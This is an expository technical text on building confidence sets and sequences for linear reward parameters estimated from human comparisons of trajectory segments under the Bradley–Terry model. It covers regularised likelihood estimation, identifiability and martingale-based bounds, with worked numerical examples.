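# Confidence sets for reward parameters estimated from comparisons of trajectory segments

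## Segment comparisons and what a confidence set promises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent is in some state s (for a robot, perhaps the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action a, and ends up in a new state. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. A segment is a sequence of consecutive states and actions from a trajectory, and can be as short as a single step or as long as the whole trajectory.

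A reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to every state and action, but for many tasks nobody can write that function down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express good scrambling as a function of the robot's sensors, though a person who watches two attempts can usually tell which one went better. Preference-based reward learning uses such judgments instead of observed rewards. A person compares pairs of trajectory segments, and the learner looks for the reward function that best explains the answers. Because the answers are noisy and finite in number, they leave some doubt about that function. A confidence set expresses this doubt as a region around the estimate that contains the true parameters with a stated probability.

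### From rewards to answers

Most of the theory takes the reward to be linear in a list of features:

r(s, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(s, a)⟩

Here φ(s, a) is a vector of d numbers that describe the step, θ* is a vector of d unknown weights (the reward parameter), and the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". This linear form is less restrictive than it seems, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated. At one extreme, every state-action pair has its own feature, and θ* is the table of all rewards.

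The total reward of a segment is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Since the reward is linear in the features, one can add up the features first and multiply by θ* once at the end, so a single vector of d numbers represents a segment of any length. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) weights the sum by multiplying the features of step h by γ^h for some γ below 1. This keeps the sum finite for endless trajectories, and the total reward is still linear in θ*. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows the feature vector to be any known function of the whole trajectory, with the plain sum as a special case, so judgements can depend on the order of events.

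Now take two segments. The difference vector x is the summed features of the first minus those of the second, and ⟨x, θ*⟩ is the amount by which the first segment's total reward exceeds the second's. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns this gap into a probability:

P(first segment preferred) = σ(⟨x, θ*⟩), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose each step of a delivery robot has two features, the metres it advanced and the energy it used, and θ* = (2, −1). Over three steps, the first segment has feature vectors (0.5, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1), which sum to (1.5, 0.4). The second has (0.3, 0), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0), which sum to (1.0, 0.1). The difference vector is x = (0.5, 0.3), the reward gap is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, and the probability that a person prefers the first segment is 1/(1 + e^(−0.7)), or about 67%. The person therefore picks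 the segment with the lower reward about one time in three, which is ordinary noise under the model.

If θ* were twice as long, at (4, −2), the two segments would rank the same, but the probability would rise to 80%. In this model, the length of θ* therefore measures how consistently people favour the better segment.

### Why people see short clips

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that Wilson and colleagues had posed very similar queries in 2012, with simulated answers, and that Akrour and colleagues had asked for comparisons of whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons at a larger scale. Their contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 answers per task, agents in simulated robotics nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips,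 a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 answers in under an hour. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" uses comparisons rather than scores because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. It uses short clips partly to save human time. Compared with earlier work on whole trajectories, it gathered about a hundred times as many answers in less than ten times the human time. Single frames would save little more, because a rater needs a moment to understand the situation and so takes nearly as long to judge a frame as a clip. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so the study used the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to the clip.

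Their reward function was a neural network, and their raters could also call two clips equal or decline to compare them. The theory below is simpler, with linear rewards and one answer y in {0, 1} per comparison. It also provides a confidence set, which their system lacked. They estimated uncertainty about the reward by training several networks and measuring the disagreement between them. They called this a crude approximation, and using it to choose queries made performance worse on some tasks.

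### Rating one segment instead of comparing two

A person can also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one segment on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) cut each episode into m equal segments and assume that a segment earns a thumbs-up with probability σ(⟨φ(segment), θ*⟩), where φ(segment) is the segment's feature sum. They think segments are easier to rate than single steps or whole trajectories because an annotator can concentrate on one manoeuvre, such as parking or crossing a junction.

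Comparisons and ratings both give a logistic likelihood, as in ordinary logistic regression. A formula for one usually works for the other once x is set to the difference of feature sums for a comparison or to a single feature sum for a rating.

However, the level of the reward matters only for ratings. In the robot example, the total rewards are 2.6 and 1.9, so the two segments would get a thumbs-up 93% and 87% of the time. Subtracting 0.75 from the reward of every step lowers the totals to 0.35 and −0.35 and the thumbs-up rates to 59% and 41%, but the first segment is still preferred 67% of the time because both totals fall by the same amount. A rating assumes that the person has a stable idea of what deserves approval. Pacchiano and colleagues also point out that algorithms for feedback on one trajectory do not carry over directly to comparisons, since a learner that gets only comparisons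 has to choose two policies to run in every round.

### What the theory assumes

The papers differ in their methods, but the list of assumptions behind their guarantees is nearly the same everywhere.

Because the learner knows the feature map φ, the unknown reward function reduces to d unknown numbers, and a region in d dimensions can describe the uncertainty. For language models, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, take φ to be a pre-trained network without its last layer. They acknowledge that holding φ fixed is a simplification, since engineers may continue training the earlier layers too.

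The features are bounded. If each step's feature vector has norm at most L, the difference vector of two segments of ℓ steps has norm at most 2ℓL. Pacchiano and colleagues place the bound on the whole trajectory and note that it may depend on the trajectory's length. Lee, Yun and Jun (2024) assume ‖x‖ ≤ 1 in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*. Rescaling the features can always satisfy this condition, but it increases the norm of θ*.

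The reward parameter is bounded as well, ‖θ*‖ ≤ S. The two bounds together cap the reward gap at S times the largest ‖x‖. Without a cap, preference probabilities could come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, where σ is almost flat and an answer gives little information about the exact size of the gap (the curvature constant κ measures the worst case). The learner must know S, or at least an upper bound on it, because S appears in the formulas for many of the sets. Too large a value makes the region wider than necessary, while one that is too small can exclude θ* from the start, which voids the guarantee. Since the length of θ* reflects how consistent people are, choosing S means making an assumption about their consistency. With ‖x‖ ≤ 1, for example, setting S = 5 assumes that no comparison is more lopsided than σ(5), about 99.3% to 0.7%.

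The guarantee assumes realisability, meaning that the Bradley–Terry probabilities are the true ones for some parameter θ*. If this assumption fails, there is no true parameter for the confidence set to contain, and real people do depart from the model in several ways.

Each answer follows the model given everything that came before it. In symbols, the probability that yₜ = 1, given all earlier pairs and answers and the current difference vector xₜ, is σ(⟨xₜ, θ*⟩). This rules out a rater who grows tired or who tends to repeat the previous answer. It does not require the learner to fix the pairs in advance. **The pair on screen may depend on every earlier answer.**

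That freedom is essential because practical systems use it all the time. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the clips came from a policy that earlier answers had shaped, and the system chose which pairs to show by how much its networks disagreed. Such dependence breaks the standard textbook argument, which treats the pairs as fixed and the answers as independent coin flips. Suppose the learner shows pair A first, then pair B if the answer was 1 and pair C if it was 0. The list of pairs then reveals the first answer, so given the list, that answer is no longer random. A proof for adaptive data has to proceed round by round and use the fact that, when the person answers, xₜ is already fixed and only yₜ is random. Lee and colleagues argue this way. Zhu and colleagues don't need to, because their comparisons come from a dataset collected beforehand.

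### Coverage

A confidence set C is a region that the learner computes from the data by some recipe. It has coverage 1 − δ if

P(θ* ∈ C) ≥ 1 − δ

for every value of θ* within the norm bound. The choice of δ is free, and δ = 0.05 gives the familiar 95%.

The probability refers to the data. The reward parameter θ* is a fixed, unknown vector, but people's answers vary, and so do the resulting pairs and the region computed from them. If a thousand research groups put the same questions to people with the same θ* and followed the same procedure, they would get a thousand different regions, and on average at least 950 would contain θ*. Any one group's region either contains θ* or misses it. Coverage is a property of the procedure and gives no probability for that particular region.

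Zhu and colleagues state a typical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the maximum-likelihood estimate and θ* is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n)

where n is the number of comparisons, C is here a constant, and the distance gives more weight to directions that the comparisons have tested more. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Extra confidence is cheap by contrast: with d = 50, going from δ = 5% to δ = 0.1% widens the bound by less than 4%.

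### Looking more than once

A bound of this type holds for one dataset of a size fixed beforehand. Often the learner wants to recompute the region as answers come in, and then there are two different promises it might rely on:

- fixed-sample: for every n, P(θ* ∈ Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ
- time-uniform: P(θ* ∈ Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

Regions that satisfy the time-uniform promise form a confidence sequence. According to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), the key difference from the fixed-sample promise is that "for every n" stands inside the probability statement. The fixed-sample promise permits 5% of runs to miss at n = 100 and 5% to miss at n = 200. These need not be the same runs, so the share that have missed at least once can rise with n but never fall.

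Medical statisticians encountered this problem decades ago. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recall McPherson's calculation that ten unadjusted tests on accumulating data raise a nominal 5% error rate to nearly 20%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives an example closer to preference learning. It simulates respondents choosing between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose attributes have no effect on the choice, and tests for an effect after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The conventional test found a nonexistent effect at some point in about 35% of runs, compared with under 5% for the time-uniform test. The simulation's target was an average change in choice probability rather than θ*, but a 5% test of "no effect" rejects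 exactly when the matching 95% interval excludes zero, so these figures also show how often the intervals excluded the true value at some point in a run.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains that the conventional error rate climbs to 100% when the sample size has no limit. Each time the sample doubles, half of the data are new, so the interval has another, partly independent chance to miss the true value, and the sample can keep doubling indefinitely.

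A learner that selects its own comparisons can't avoid interim looks at the data, as a clinical trial can, because it recomputes the region after each answer or batch of answers and uses it to decide what to ask next. If the region misses θ* in an early round, that can lead the learner to ask about the wrong segments. Schlaginhaufen et al., Pacchiano et al. and Lee et al. therefore prove that their regions contain θ* in all rounds at once. The fixed-sample guarantee is enough for someone who collects a dataset, fits the reward once and trains one policy.

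A confidence sequence also remains valid if someone stops collecting data because the results look favorable. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that the time-uniform guarantee is equivalent to coverage of 1 − δ at every random time, including times chosen after seeing all the results.

Confidence sequences are wider than fixed-sample intervals. For the mean of observations that vary no more than a standard normal variable, one of the explicit formulas of Howard and colleagues gives a 95% interval of ±0.130 after 1,000 observations, slightly more than double the usual fixed-sample ±0.062. Their numerically computed versions stay under double across five orders of magnitude in sample size. The extra width can still change conclusions. When Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 18,021 respondents about asylum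 seekers, the conventional intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects and the confidence sequences for 20.

A crude way to turn fixed-sample sets into a confidence sequence is to replace the error level δ with 6δ/(π²n²) in round n. These levels sum to δ over all rounds, so the probability that any of the sets misses the true parameter is at most δ. The term log(1/δ) in the radius grows by about 2 log n + 0.5. But this corrects only for the number of times the set is computed. If the original proof treated the pairs as fixed and the learner chose them adaptively, every set in the sequence may be invalid, and dividing δ differently will not fix that.

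### How a Bayesian region differs

A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of θ*, and updates it with the answers to get a posterior. A credible region is any region that holds 1 − δ of the posterior probability. If δ = 0.05, one can say that θ* lies in this particular region with probability 95%, though that claim is only as reliable as the prior. People usually want to say the same thing about a confidence set.

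A 95% credible interval can contain the true parameter much less than 95% of the time for some values of that parameter. Suppose the prior for θ* is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the learner sees a single measurement z, equal to θ* plus standard normal noise. The 95% credible interval is then z/2 ± 1.39. It contains θ* 99.4% of the time if θ* is 0, but only 41% of the time if θ* is 3, because the prior pulls the interval towards zero. Averaged over the prior, the rate is exactly 95%. A 95% confidence set must contain θ* at least 95% of the time for every possible value of θ*, including 3.

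Opinions differ on whether checking the data repeatedly undermines Bayesian inference. If θ* really was drawn from the prior, the region contains θ* with probability 95% at whatever round the learner stops, even if the data determine when that is. The probability that the regions from all rounds simultaneously contain θ* can be lower. For one fixed θ*, the 95% guarantee does not hold in general. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) simulated 10,000 tests between two identical options under continuous monitoring, and the false alarm rate of the Bayesian test it included exceeded the 5% target. The paper fairly notes that Bayesian methods are not designed to control that rate.

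Some proofs of confidence sequences use priors. Lee and colleagues average a likelihood ratio over a uniform distribution on the allowed parameters and derive a region with time-uniform coverage for every θ* of norm at most S. The distribution is only a proof device, so the guarantee does not require θ* to have been drawn from it. A poor choice of distribution would make the region larger, but the guarantee would still hold.

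## The regularised likelihood estimate and what comparisons can identify

Most of the regions in later sections are built around a best guess at θ*. Given n comparisons with difference vectors x₁, …, xₙ and answers y₁, …, yₙ, the likelihood of a candidate θ is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model with that θ assigns to the observed answers. It is a product of one factor per comparison, σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) if the person preferred the first segment and 1 − σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) otherwise. The product form holds even if the learner picked the pairs adaptively, because the selection rule depends on past answers and not on θ.

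The regularised estimate maximises the logarithm of this product minus a penalty on the length of θ:

L(θ) = Σₜ [yₜ log σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩))] − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) uses this function for a learner that repeatedly picks one option and sees a yes or a no. Pacchiano and colleagues use it for pairs of trajectories.

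### Gradient and Hessian

The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and that of log(1 − σ(z)) is −σ(z). Weighting these by y and 1 − y leaves y − σ(z), so the gradient is

∇L(θ) = Σₜ (yₜ − σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩)) xₜ − λθ

Each comparison pulls θ along its own difference vector, by an amount equal to the gap between the answer and the predicted probability. The penalty pulls θ back towards zero. Faury and colleagues collect the terms that depend on θ into one map:

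g(θ) = Σₜ σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) xₜ + λθ

The gradient is zero when g(θ) = Σₜ yₜxₜ. So if we ignore the penalty, the estimate is the θ for which the predicted sum of "preferred" difference vectors equals the observed sum.

Differentiating once more and flipping the sign gives the Hessian:

H(θ) = Σₜ σ′(⟨xₜ, θ⟩) xₜxₜᵀ + λI

where I is the identity matrix and σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope σ′ is largest, at 1/4, when the model predicts a coin flip, and it approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty. A comparison adds to the Hessian only along its own difference vector, and it adds most when the two segments are nearly equal in reward.

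For any nonzero vector v, vᵀH(θ)v is at least λ‖v‖², which is positive, so L is strictly concave and has at most one maximiser. The log-likelihood is never above zero and the penalty grows without bound, so L falls to minus infinity as ‖θ‖ grows, which guarantees that a maximiser exists.

### A running example

This example has two features and two kinds of comparison, with λ = 1. In 40 comparisons the segments differ by x = (1, 0), and people prefer the first segment 30 times. In another 10 the segments differ by x = (0, 1), and people prefer the first segment 6 times.

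Each comparison involves only one coordinate of θ, so the problem splits in two. Without the penalty, the predicted probabilities must equal the observed shares of 75% and 60%, which gives θ₁ = log(30/10) = 1.099 and θ₂ = log(6/4) = 0.405. With the penalty, the equations are

30 − 40σ(θ₁) − θ₁ = 0 and 6 − 10σ(θ₂) − θ₂ = 0

The equations have no closed-form solution, but Newton's method solves them quickly. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adds H⁻¹∇L. At θ = (0, 0) the gradient is (10, 1) and the Hessian is diag(11, 3.5), so the first step gives (0.909, 0.286). The second gives (0.972, 0.287), and the third settles at (0.973, 0.287).

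As a check, σ(0.973) = 0.7257 gives 40 × 0.7257 + 0.973 = 30.00, and σ(0.287) = 0.5713 gives 10 × 0.5713 + 0.287 = 6.00. The Hessian entries are 40 × 0.7257 × 0.2743 + 1 = 8.96 and 10 × 0.5713 × 0.4287 + 1 = 3.45.

| Difference vector | Comparisons | First segment preferred | Unpenalised estimate | Regularised estimate | Hessian entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 40 | 30 | 1.099 | 0.973 | 8.96 |
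| (0, 1) | 10 | 6 | 0.405 | 0.287 | 3.45 |

### When some θ explains every answer

Without the penalty, the likelihood may have no maximiser. Suppose some vector b satisfies ⟨xₜ, b⟩ > 0 whenever the person preferred the first segment and ⟨xₜ, b⟩ < 0 whenever they preferred the second. Then b predicts every answer correctly, and scaling it up raises the probability assigned to each of those answers. The log-likelihood therefore increases towards zero as b is scaled up, but never reaches it. Statisticians call such data completely separated. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) notes that the estimate can fail to exist even with far more observations than parameters.

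A milder version, quasi-complete separation, would occur in the running example if people had preferred the first segment in all 10 of the (0, 1) comparisons. The first coordinate of the estimate would stay at 1.099, because the answers that determine it still disagree with one another, but the second would grow to infinity. As *On functional logistic regression* (2018) explains, the log-likelihood then has an upper limit below zero (here about −22.5) that no θ attains.

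Software may not flag the problem. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) shows that with R's standard fitting function on separated data, the norm of the estimate grows at each iteration while the log-likelihood flattens out. A program that stops when the likelihood stops improving will return a large estimate whose size depends mostly on the stopping rule.

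This can easily happen in preference learning. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, some b gives every comparison the right sign, so the data are separated whatever people answered. A reward model with a few thousand features is in this position when data collection begins. Even with more comparisons than parameters, the estimate may not exist. *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood* (2023) cites a result of Candès and Sur that, for large problems with suitably random covariates, the estimate exists only in a narrow range of combinations of d/n and signal strength.

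The penalty keeps the estimate finite. Since L at the maximiser is at least L(0) = −n log 2, the norm of the regularised estimate is at most √(2n log 2/λ). But on separated data, the estimate depends largely on λ. When 10 out of 10 answers are in favour, the second coordinate is 1.63 for λ = 1, 3.36 for λ = 0.1 and 5.25 for λ = 0.01. We can conclude from the answers that the weight is probably positive and not small, but we learn little about how large it is.

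### Bias towards zero, and the Gaussian prior

The penalty has a cost on ordinary data too. In the running example it lowers the first weight by 11% and the second by 29%. For n comparisons along a single coordinate, the estimate is roughly the unpenalised one multiplied by

nσ′/(nσ′ + λ)

The factor is 7.96/8.96 = 0.89 for the first coordinate and 2.45/3.45 = 0.71 for the second. Regularisation shrinks a weight more when the comparisons have tested it less. With ten times as many comparisons and the same shares, the estimate would be (1.084, 0.389), so the bias fades as data accumulate if λ stays fixed.

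Uneven shrinkage changes the direction of θ as well as its length, which can reverse a ranking. For a new pair with x = (−0.3, 0.9), the reward gap is +0.035 under the unpenalised estimate, which ranks the first segment higher, and −0.033 under the regularised estimate, which ranks the second higher. Both gaps are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the weights, which is a good reason not to act on a point estimate alone.

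The regularised estimate is also the most probable θ under a Bayesian posterior if each coordinate of θ* has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The logarithm of that prior density is −(λ/2)‖θ‖² plus a constant, so adding the log-likelihood gives the log posterior density, which equals L(θ) up to a constant. Setting λ = 1 amounts to a prior belief that each weight lies within ±1.96 with probability 95%. The Hessian at the estimate gives a normal approximation to the posterior, with standard deviations 1/√8.96 = 0.33 and 1/√3.45 = 0.54.

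Interpreting λ as the strength of a prior helps in choosing it, but the theory often sets λ for other reasons. Faury and colleagues use λ = d log T, where T is the planned number of rounds, because it improves their bound. With d = 2 and T = 50, λ is about 7.8, and the estimate in the running example would drop to (0.57, 0.10). This choice makes little sense as a prior, because planning a longer experiment is no reason to be more certain that the weights are small, so λ is better regarded here as a device for the proof.

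The penalty also depends on the units of the features. If a feature is measured in centimetres instead of metres, its weight becomes a hundred times smaller and the penalty on it almost disappears. The unpenalised estimate, where it exists, makes the same predictions in either unit.

### Keeping the estimate within the bound S

The theory assumes ‖θ*‖ ≤ S. The penalty grows with the norm of the vector but does not cap it, so the norm of the regularised estimate may exceed S. In the running example, the estimate has norm √(0.973² + 0.287²) = 1.014, which puts it just outside the allowed ball if S = 1.

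This matters because many proofs replace the slope of σ by its smallest value over the allowed parameters, which is 1/κ. Outside the ball the slope can be smaller than this, and the inequality fails. By the bound above, setting λ = 2n log 2/S² always guarantees that the estimate lies in the ball, but with 50 comparisons and S = 1 that is 69, which would shrink the first weight to about 0.13. Lee and colleagues note that heavy regularisation may also introduce extra factors of S into the size of the confidence set.

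Faury and colleagues instead project the estimate back into the ball. Writing θ̂ for the regularised estimate, they choose

the θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ S that minimises ‖g(θ) − g(θ̂)‖ in the norm of H(θ)⁻¹

where the norm of a vector v under a matrix A is √(vᵀAv). Pacchiano and colleagues do the same with V⁻¹ in place of H(θ)⁻¹. Here V is the design matrix Σₜ xₜxₜᵀ + κλI, which records how often the comparisons have tested each direction without weighting them by the slope of σ.

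The projection measures distance between values of g rather than between the parameters themselves because g(θ̂) − g(θ*) equals the sum of the random errors in the answers, each multiplied by its difference vector, minus λθ*. Probability theory can bound such a sum directly. Since θ* is in the ball, the projected point is no farther from θ̂ than θ* is in this measure, so any bound on the distance from θ̂ to θ* also bounds the distance from θ̂ to the projected point.

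The minimisation is hard to compute because g is curved, which makes the problem non-convex, so a descent method may stop at a local minimum that is not global. Lee and colleagues call the projections that give tight sets intractable for this reason. Faury and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it rare in practice. The learner computes θ̂ by Newton's method or something similar and projects only if the norm of θ̂ exceeds S, which they say it usually doesn't.

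The constrained estimate maximises the log-likelihood, without a penalty, over all θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ S, so it needs no projection. The log-likelihood is concave and the ball is convex, so every local maximum is a global one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this estimate for trajectory comparisons and suggest standard methods such as L-BFGS, which approximates the Hessian from successive gradients. Plain L-BFGS cannot enforce a norm limit, but one can first use it to maximise without the constraint. If the result has norm at most S, it is the constrained estimate. If its norm exceeds S or grows without bound, one can add a penalty and adjust λ until the maximiser has norm exactly S. This works because a constrained estimate on the boundary is always the regularised estimate for some λ.

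In the running example with S = 1, the constrained estimate is (0.961, 0.278), which corresponds to λ ≈ 1.11. Both projections also give about (0.96, 0.28), so the choice between them hardly matters here. With S = 2, the constraint has no effect and the constrained estimate equals the unpenalised one, (1.099, 0.405). On separated data, the constrained estimate always lies on the boundary, so S controls its size as λ does for the regularised estimate.

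### Directions that no comparison has tested

The likelihood depends on θ only through the reward gaps ⟨xₜ, θ⟩. If a vector v is perpendicular to every difference vector xₜ, adding any multiple of v to θ leaves all the gaps unchanged, so the probability of every answer also stays the same. The data can therefore identify only the component of θ* in the span of the difference vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

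What the regularised estimate does outside the span follows from setting the gradient to zero:

θ̂ = (1/λ) Σₜ (yₜ − σ(⟨xₜ, θ̂⟩)) xₜ

The regularised estimate is a weighted sum of difference vectors, so its component in any untested direction is zero. Suppose the running example had a third feature on which the two segments never differed. Its estimated weight would be 0 and its Hessian entry would be λ = 1. Even if the true weight were 3, the estimate would still be 0 after a million more comparisons of the same two kinds. The constrained estimate has no penalty, so when the ball leaves room for the third weight to vary, many values of that weight maximise the likelihood equally well, and the one the solver returns depends on its starting point.

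Features that always change together cause the same problem less obviously. If a delivery robot's speed and noise differ by equal amounts in every pair, all the difference vectors are multiples of (1, 1), and the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. The penalty then splits the sum equally, because that gives the shortest vector. A true θ* of (3, −1) would be estimated as (1, 1), apart from shrinkage, which wrongly gives noise a positive weight.

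Whether this is harmful depends on how the reward is used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat ambiguity as acceptable when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the application. For the robot, the wrong split is harmless as long as speed and noise stay linked, but it matters when the learner considers a policy that is fast and quiet.

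### Adding a constant to every step

The most common untested direction is a constant shift in the reward. Adding a constant c to the reward of every step changes the gap in total reward between two segments of lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ by c(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). This change is zero when the lengths are equal, so the shift in the delivery-robot example left the preference probability at 67%.

If that robot's second segment loses its last step, its total is 1.3 against 2.6 for the first. The gap is then 1.3 and the probability is 79%. Lowering every step's reward by 0.75 reduces the gap to 0.55 and the probability to 63%, so the answers now carry information about the level.

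The linear model allows a shift when some combination of the features equals 1 at every step. The entry of x for that combination is ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. If no such combination exists, the model excludes shifts by assumption.

If every episode lasts equally long, a shift changes the return of all policies by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. It can when episode lengths vary, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their grid world, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. If the reward is raised to +1 per step, the best policy avoids the goal for as long as it can. Comparisons of equal-length segments give identical data in both cases. In their experiments with episodes of varying length, learning from summed rewards did "catastrophically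 poorly" with both simulated and human answers unless they added a fix. They suspect that this partly explains why other studies force all episodes to the same length.

The penalty does not prevent the estimate from assigning positive rewards where the true rewards are negative. If the reward is a table with one weight for each state-action pair, the entries of x are differences in how often each pair occurs, and for segments of equal length they sum to zero. The regularised estimate is a weighted sum of such vectors, so its entries also sum to zero. Unless the estimated rewards are all zero, some are positive, even if every true reward is −1. An agent that can loop through state-action pairs with positive estimates may never finish the task.

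Comparing segments of different lengths removes the ambiguity, provided that people judge by total reward as the model assumes. Such pairs arise when one segment reaches the end of an episode. If the reward after the end is fixed at zero, a shift changes the reward only at steps before the end, and the two segments have different numbers of those steps.

### Short segments, whole trajectories and noise

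Skalse and colleagues work out what remains ambiguous about the reward after infinitely many comparisons when no linear model restricts it. If people compare segments of every length, starting anywhere, their answers determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The result relies on some unusual comparisons, such as between a single step and an empty segment, where people must judge whether the step is better than nothing.

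Comparisons of whole trajectories from the starting states leave more of the reward undetermined. For any function Φ of the state that is zero at terminal states, we can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₁), where s₁ is the starting state. If Φ has the same value at every starting state, this remainder is the same for both trajectories and doesn't affect the comparison. This change, called potential shaping, preserves the optimal policies, so the ambiguity does no harm when the goal is to find a good policy. Trajectory comparisons also don't constrain the rewards for transitions that the agent can't reach, which could matter if the environment later changes.

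A constant shift is a special case of potential shaping if episodes never end, because setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds c to the reward at each step. This doesn't work when there are terminal states, since Φ must be zero there. That agrees with the point about lengths, because episodes that can end at different times give trajectories of different lengths.

Most experiments use segments of one fixed length. Skalse and colleagues leave the exact ambiguity in this case as an open question, but it can be larger than a constant shift. For example, if a machine alternates between two steps and a rater sees only two-step clips, every clip contains one step of each kind. Every difference vector is then zero, and the rater's answers carry no information about which step is better. Comparisons of one-step clips would provide that information.

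These results also depend on noise. If people always chose the segment with the higher reward, their answers would give the order of the segments but not the sizes of the gaps between them. The data would also be separated, so there would be no finite unpenalised estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two segments can be estimated from how often people choose the one with the lower reward. Knox and colleagues give an example where the sizes of the gaps matter. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9.

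A person who answered without noise would rank the three outcomes identically in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model the cases differ, because people would choose the safe outcome over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Infinite data would therefore identify the prize's value, but with a few hundred answers the prize would win every time in nearly every dataset, and its estimated value would depend on λ or S.

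## Ellipsoids built from the likelihood's gradient

A confidence set needs a bound on how far the regularised estimate θ̂ can lie from θ*. One way to get such a bound starts from the gradient of the penalised likelihood. The gradient is zero at θ̂, so g(θ̂) = Σₜ yₜxₜ, where g(θ) = Σₜ σ(⟨xₜ, θ⟩)xₜ + λθ is the map from the previous section. Let εₜ = yₜ − σ(⟨xₜ, θ*⟩) be the noise in answer t, the gap between the answer and its true probability. Subtracting g(θ*) from both sides gives

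g(θ̂) − g(θ*) = Σₜ εₜxₜ − λθ*

The last term comes from the penalty and has norm at most λS. The sum Z = Σₜ εₜxₜ is random, and most of the probability theory is needed to bound it. A second step converts the bound on g(θ̂) − g(θ*) into a bound on the parameter error θ̂ − θ*, which introduces the curvature constant κ.

### Bounding the noise sum

If a person prefers the first segment with probability 67%, the noise is 0.33 when they choose it and −0.67 when they don't, which averages to zero. Since xₜ is already fixed when the person answers, εₜxₜ also averages to zero given the past. This makes the εₜxₜ a martingale difference sequence. The proof needs no stronger condition, such as independence between rounds, so the learner may choose pairs adaptively. But it may not drop answers after seeing them. If it discarded the answers that contradicted its current estimate, the remaining noise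 would no longer average to zero.

The noise must also have light tails. The standard condition, with a constant R, is

E[exp(uεₜ) | past] ≤ exp(u²R²/2) for every number u

A variable that meets it is called sub-Gaussian. Because εₜ takes two values exactly 1 apart, Hoeffding's lemma gives R = 1/2.

The sum Z tends to be larger in directions that the comparisons have tested more often, so a useful bound has to scale it by the amount of testing. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, in all rounds at once,

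‖Z‖²_{V⁻¹} ≤ 2R² log( √(det V / det V₀) / δ )

Here V₀ is the design matrix before any comparison, which in our case is κλI. These inequalities are called self-normalised because the sum and the matrix that scales it are computed from the same data.

The proof is short. Fix a vector u and follow the quantity

M(u) = exp( ⟨u, Z⟩/R − ½ Σₜ ⟨u, xₜ⟩² )

as the answers come in. It starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by a random factor. By the sub-Gaussian condition, the expected factor is at most 1 whatever happened before. M(u) therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who never gets a favourable bet, and the probability that such a fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

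A bound for one u controls Z in one direction only. To cover all directions, the proof averages M(u) over vectors u drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance V₀⁻¹. The average is still the fortune of such a gambler, and the integral has a closed form:

√(det V₀ / det V) · exp( ‖Z‖²_{V⁻¹} / (2R²) )

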